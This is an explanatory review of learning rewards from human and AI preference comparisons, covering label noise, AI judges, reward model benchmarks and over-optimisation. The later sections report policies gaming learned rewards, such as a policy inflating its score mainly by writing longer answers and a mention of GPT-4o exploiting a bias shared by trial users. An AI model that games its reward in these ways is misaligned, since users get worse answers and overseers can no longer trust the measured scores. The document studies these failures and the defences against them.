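1. Train two networks on recordings without any rewards. One learns which states tend to follow an action, and the other turns each state $s$ into a list of numbers $B(s)$.
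2. At the same time, train a policy that takes a task vector $z$ as an extra input. Different vectors produce different behaviour.
3. Use people's comparisons to find the vector for the task they want. A clip's score is $z\cdot\bar B$, where $\bar B$ is the average of $B(s)$ over the clip, and the loss has the Bradley-Terry form.
4. Adjust the networks and the vector together.

If the networks stay fixed, step 3 fits only a few hundred numbers, and the loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With 2,000 simulated comparisons, the full method averaged 847 across four tasks for a four-legged robot, compared with 631 for the best competitor. Cutting the comparisons to 200 lowered performance by only about 10 percent.

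The method depends on what the recordings contain. In one task, a moving point had to reach the bottom right corner of a square, which the recordings rarely showed. The method scored 6 there, while an existing method scored 78. The advantage also shrank with real people's labels. In a button-pressing task, the method succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for an existing method. It beat the best existing method on one of the two pen-turning tasks but lost to it on the other. Yang and colleagues think the loss was probably due to too few recordings for pretraining.

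### What happens when annotators make mistakes

The label counts come from very different tests:

| Method | Task | Labels | Source of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Walking and running | 1,400 | Error-free program | Matched the true reward |
| PEBBLE | Backflip | 50 | The researchers | Learned the movement |
| SURF | Opening a window | 400 | Error-free program | Matched the true reward |
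| Yang and colleagues | Four-legged robot | 200 | Program | About 10% below the result with 2,000 |
| Zhou and Biyik | Twelve robot and maze tasks | 60 | Program with random errors | Equal to or slightly below the true reward |
| Asghari and colleagues | Chatbot | Under 20,000 | Another reward model | Matched usual training on 200,000 |

Most of these numbers are probably optimistic for human annotators. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated annotators that each make a particular kind of error. One reverses 10 percent of its answers, another chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, and a third gives more weight to the end of a clip. Others report ties or skip pairs in which both clips are bad. PEBBLE and the older method did well with correct answers but often poorly with reversed or random ones, and label smoothing didn't help. On the four-legged robot,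 annotators that reported ties or skipped bad pairs were more useful than one that always named the better clip.

Their results also show that spreading the questions as widely as possible over the recorded clips did no better than random selection. Clips can differ in many ways that have no effect on the reward, so covering more behaviour doesn't necessarily cover what matters for the reward.

### Near-ties

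*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the idea that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore the most informative to ask about. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information one answer gives about the weights is $p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$. For the same feature difference, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an exact tie and 0.045 for a reward difference of 3, so the tie is more than five times as informative.

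But people also answer near-ties least consistently, and not all near-ties are useful. A fast lift with a collision may be about as good as a slow lift without one, and people's choices then show how much speed is worth a collision. Two almost identical lifts also have nearly equal scores, but $\Delta\phi$ is close to zero, so the answer reveals almost nothing. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people answer unreliably both when two items are nearly identical and when they have nothing in common, and includes this in its formula for choosing questions.

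In B-Pref, choosing uncertain pairs led to more ties than random selection, but also to better policies. However, the annotator was simulated and labelled those ties as ties. If people have to pick a side, choosing near-ties will produce many labels that reflect only the annotators' habits, so a tie option is especially important when pairs are chosen by uncertainty.

### One label each or several?

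If annotators err on difficult pairs, the designer can ask three people instead of one, but each repeated question uses up a label that could have gone to a new pair. Suppose the budget is 1,000 labels and the flip rate is 0.2. A majority of three is wrong when two or three of them err:

$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

As with other random flips, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ reduces the information in a label for a close pair by the factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$:

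| | 1,000 pairs labelled once | 333 pairs labelled three times |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 10.4% |
| Expected wrong labels | 200 | 35 |
| Information per pair, compared with a clean label | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Equivalent number of clean labels | 360 | 209 |

Labelling new pairs is about 70 percent better, even though it produces nearly six times as many wrong labels. Giving unanimous votes more weight than split ones raises the second total only to about 220. The advantage shrinks to about 20 percent when one option leads by 3 points. New pairs can also cover more features.

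The calculation assumes that errors are random, that new pairs take no effort to produce, and that the loss accounts for the flip rate. Repeating a question makes more sense when each new clip requires a run on a physical robot. A designer also needs some repeated labels to estimate the flip rate and find out which annotators are reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats choosing the annotator as part of choosing the question, so a difficult pair could go to the person most likely to judge it well.

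Annotators can also give more information per question. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends asking them to pick the best of a larger set of options when human labels are scarce. Annotators can instead rank several answers, and a ranking of four contains six comparisons. Developers often train on these six as if they were separate, but Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the ranking as a whole gives more precise weights when there is enough data.

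### Labels written by AI

Language models can supply comparisons far more cheaply than people. According to *Balancing the Budget* (2025), a preference label from GPT-4o cost $0.0011 at February 2025 prices, while an earlier study had paid $0.67 for a human label, about 600 times as much.

Language models often agree with human annotators about as much as the annotators agree with each other. *TaP* (2025) compared judgements on 300 prompts. Human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80 percent of the time. They agreed with language models close to 80 percent of the time, and 90 percent in one case. The language models agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time.

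That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer or are individually more accurate. Using different vendors doesn't solve the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges from different vendors agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and this also held for each vendor's more capable model.

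A majority vote among AI judges therefore helps less than the earlier calculation suggests. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If half of each judge's errors are shared by all judges, their majority is wrong about 13 percent of the time instead of 10.4 percent, and adding more judges can't bring that below 10 percent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adds that checking the models' answers for contradictions doesn't expose shared errors that are consistent with one another.

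Agreement among judges is still somewhat useful for filtering labels. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, three AI judges compared pairs of corrected texts. Where people reached a consensus, unanimous AI labels matched it 77 percent of the time, while split labels matched it 58 percent of the time. The study used only 100 pairs for this comparison.

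Combining people and AI can work better than using either alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several labelling procedures with a set of labels that people had checked:

| Procedure | Clear-cut preferences | Debatable preferences |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

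A designer can also let AI label everything and send only doubtful pairs to people. *RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model to find labels that are probably wrong, has people correct them, and repeats the process. It reports quality comparable to fully human labels with much less human work. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method that predicts how well a reward model would do with different mixtures of human and AI labels, and uses those predictions to assign each comparison to a person or an AI. Its experiments covered reward models and choosing the best of several answers, but not training a policy.

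Having people review only the cases where a classifier has low confidence will catch its errors only if it has low confidence in them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate speech classifiers trained on AI labels with ones trained on human labels. Classifiers trained on $29 of AI labels beat those trained on $316 of human labels in three of four cases. But the AI-trained classifiers gave 11 to 39 percent of their errors a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2 to 14 percent for those trained on human labels.

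## Checking whether the learned reward is usable

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. The model gets a pair right if it scores the answer the annotator chose higher than the other one. But the test labels come from the same kind of annotators as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of errors.

### Accuracy on noisy test labels

Suppose a reward model picks the truly better answer in a share $a$ of pairs, and labels flip at random at a rate $\varepsilon$. The model matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

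$$m = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon$$

With a flip rate of 0.25, a model that is right 90 percent of the time scores $0.675 + 0.025$, or 70 percent, and a perfect model scores 75 percent. The flips also halve the differences between models. True accuracies of 80 and 90 percent become 65 and 70 percent, so telling the models apart takes more test pairs.

A designer who knows the flip rate can reverse the formula to estimate true accuracy, but the estimate is sensitive to that rate. A measured accuracy of 68 percent implies a true accuracy of 80 percent if the flip rate is 0.20, 86 percent if it is 0.25, and 95 percent if it is 0.30.

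Biased errors in test labels are worse than random ones because they can reverse the ranking of models. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, and all the wrong ones favour the longer answer. A reward model that has learned to make exactly the same errors scores 100 percent, while one that always picks the better answer scores 75 percent.

Benchmarks can reduce the problem by using checked answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. Programs check whether an answer follows a precise instruction, people verify the mathematics, and two language models must agree on whether an answer is factually accurate. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing picks the good one 25 percent of the time. Strong reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. However, checking works best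 when answers are clearly right or wrong, and developers most need reward models for tasks without such clear-cut answers.

### Calibration and score gaps

Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so a model that gives the better answer a 51 percent chance of winning has the same accuracy on that pair as one that gives it 99 percent. Calibration measures whether these probabilities are right. Among pairs where the model gives answer A a 90 percent chance of winning, annotators should choose A 90 percent of the time.

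Suppose a reward model scores A 4 points higher than B on many pairs. It predicts that people will choose A 98 percent of the time, but they choose A only 80 percent of the time. The correct gap is $\log 4$, or about 1.4, so the designer can divide all scores by 2.9. This leaves every ranking unchanged, but a KL penalty with the same coefficient will then count 2.9 times as much relative to the reward. A single divisor can't correct a model that is overconfident on some topics and underconfident on others.

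Noisy test labels also distort this calibration check. Random flips make clear preferences look weaker than they are, so a reward model with the correct score gaps between responses looks overconfident. If the same noise in the training labels has shrunk a model's score gaps, that model looks perfectly calibrated.

RewardBench 2 also tests the size of score gaps, using questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, a policy may gain more from always answering "green" than from avoiding mistakes. The benchmark's highest-ranked models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this part.

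### Benchmark scores and trained policies

A benchmark is useful to a developer if it predicts how good the trained policy will be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each in turn as the true reward and trained policies on the other nine. They then measured each policy's improvement as a fraction of the improvement from training on the true reward. If training on the true reward gains 2 points and training on another model gains 1.5, the fraction is 0.75.

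The table shows how strongly accuracy correlated with the results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none:

| Study | Best-of-$N$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 0.87 | Good reward models all gave similar results |
| Lai and colleagues | Not tested | 0.22 to 0.38 |

Malik and colleagues based their best-of-$N$ result on 113 reward models, and they also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and training with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark raised that average to about 60. Very poor reward models led to lower averages, so the benchmark can rule them out.

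Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built on a different language model than the policy. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the third study in the table, compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasoning. Their scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. The researchers then used each model to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

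The reward model behind the collapse more often chose the right answer for a bad reason. In one example, a user froze during a presentation. The sympathetic answer is better, but a reward model may prefer it because it contains a bulleted list, and a policy trained on that judgement learns to write lists. On HelpSteer3, this model's reasons for its correct choices didn't match the reference explanations 59 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the other model.

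A measure that counted a judgment as correct only when both the choice and the reason were right correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations are less conclusive than they look because the analysis included only a few reward models, and some of them had learned from reference explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro, which also wrote the test's references and judged whether the models' reasons matched them. Still, when Lai and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter reward model for sound reasons as well as correct choices, a policy trained with it averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 when they rewarded choices alone.

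Other results are also reasons not to choose a reward model by its rank. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and policy quality among the top models. For personal preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* reports a rank correlation of only 0.37 between its scores and the results of reinforcement learning, though this is higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 for two older tests.

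The choice of test pairs affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality. For reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs that compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one. For best-of-$N$, pairs that compared a middling answer with a poor one worked better. This is probably because reinforcement learning moves the policy towards better answers, so the reward model has to be right about those.

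### Scores that barely vary

A reward model can also rank answers correctly and still teach slowly, as Razin and colleagues found when they compressed the scores of a perfect ranking. The cause lies in how the policy learns. For a simple policy that chooses among a fixed list of answers, each update changes the preference for answer $i$ in proportion to

$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. If two answers are equally likely and score 1.0 and 1.2, the push on each has a size of 0.05. If they score 0 and 2, it is 0.5.

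Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the variance of the scores over the answers the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of $-1/3$, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

To test the effect, they trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset, and brought all scores to a common scale:

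| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on none of the policy's answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark built from the dataset's answers would rate the first model well above the third, although the third is better at judging what the policy writes. After one pass of policy training, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the researchers had included the compressed perfect ranking.

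High variance doesn't help if the ranking is poor. In a further test with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score spread its scores for the answers most widely for every starting policy. The reward it assigned rose fastest in training, but the true reward did not rise to match. The best of the four also differed between starting policies, which may help explain why reward models built from a different language model did badly in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

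### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them.

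The label always went to the answer with the higher true reward, so the data contained no label noise. Any decline in true reward therefore came from what the smaller models failed to learn, and wrong labels would add to it. The researchers also tried sampling labels with probabilities based on the score difference, but this gave noisier results.

The distance a policy has moved is $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. The true reward followed these curves:

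$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers:

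| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy started better and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

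More recent work has found the same pattern in other methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that DPO also degrades when the policy moves far from its starting point, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

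### When small errors matter

Searching for high scores also finds answers whose scores are too high. Suppose a reward model scores one answer in 1,000 ten points too high and is otherwise exact. The average error is 0.01 points, and at most 0.2 percent of random test pairs contain such an answer, so the fault barely changes the measured accuracy. The chance that a sample includes an overrated answer is about 1 percent with 10 answers and 63 percent with 1,000. If the sample includes one, it will usually get the highest score and be selected. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it trains the policy to write such answers more often.

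Many errors are harmless, such as a constant added to the scores of all answers to the same prompt. If no score is wrong by more than 0.1 points, the highest-scoring answer can't be more than 0.2 points worse than the best one available, but a low average error doesn't guarantee this.

Independent random errors are wasteful but don't reverse progress. If true rewards and errors both follow normal distributions with variances $V_r$ and $V_e$ and an average of zero, an answer with score $\hat r$ has an expected true reward of

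$$\frac{V_r}{V_r+V_e}\,\hat r$$

When the true reward and the error have equal variances, an answer that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. A higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so this kind of error can't produce the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, such as much longer ones.

### How far the data can take a policy

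A designer who has $M$ comparisons needs to know how far the policy can safely move. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* answers this with a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which a share $p$ suits any given prompt. At best, the policy can find the best of these, and the largest of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. The KL divergence $K$ sets a second limit, so the gain is at most

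$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p = 0.01$, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to $3.3s$ and support a KL divergence of about 5.3. A million comparisons raise these figures only to $4.5s$ and 9.9.

The researchers tested the predicted relationship between the number of comparisons, $M$, and the best true reward. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest learned reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best true reward, $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, and growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57.1 percent.

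The experiments tested best-of-$N$ and a reweighting of answers from the starting policy, but not reinforcement learning. A limit on KL divergence doesn't carry over between methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches the same improvement at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$N$.

### Defences during policy training

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The true reward at a given distance was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds, the penalty can keep a policy from passing the peak in true reward, but only if the designer knows roughly where that peak is.

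Ensembles give the policy less to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with smaller public models and also with 25 percent of the labels flipped. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting values and order, then combined the scores in three ways. The example scores below are made up:

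| Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 12 | 4 | 1 | −4.2 |

Averaging picks the second answer because one model scores it too highly. The other two rules are pessimistic and pick the first answer, to which the models give similar scores.

In best-of-$n$ with flipped labels, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75 percent over a single reward model, compared with 30 percent with clean labels. The plain average still led to over-optimisation with flipped labels, but the pessimistic rules did not.

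With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation on their own but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final performance.

An ensemble protects only against errors that its members don't share, so it can't correct a bias that all five learned from the annotators. Duan and colleagues also point out that training and running several large models takes a lot of compute, which is one reason their method estimates uncertainty within a single reward model.

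Fresh labels on the policy's new answers correct the reward model where the policy is currently searching. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If the designer retrains the reward model $k$ times at equal distances and the coefficients stay the same, the final true reward rises by

$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

With $\beta = 0.2$ and $d = 10$, using four rounds instead of one is predicted to add 2.8 points. They did not test this. Measurements by Razin and colleagues support part of the reasoning, since training on the policy's own answers raised accuracy on such answers from 58.7 to 66.0 percent and doubled the variance of the scores.

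People also need to compare the policy's answers with those of earlier versions during training, because they can't tell from the reward model's own score when true quality starts to fall. Label noise means they need more comparisons. With a flip rate of 0.25, a new policy that would win 60 percent of comparisons with clean labels wins only 55 percent. Distinguishing that from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons instead of 100. If the judges share the bias that the policy exploits, as OpenAI's trial users may have done with GPT-4o, more comparisons won't expose that bias.
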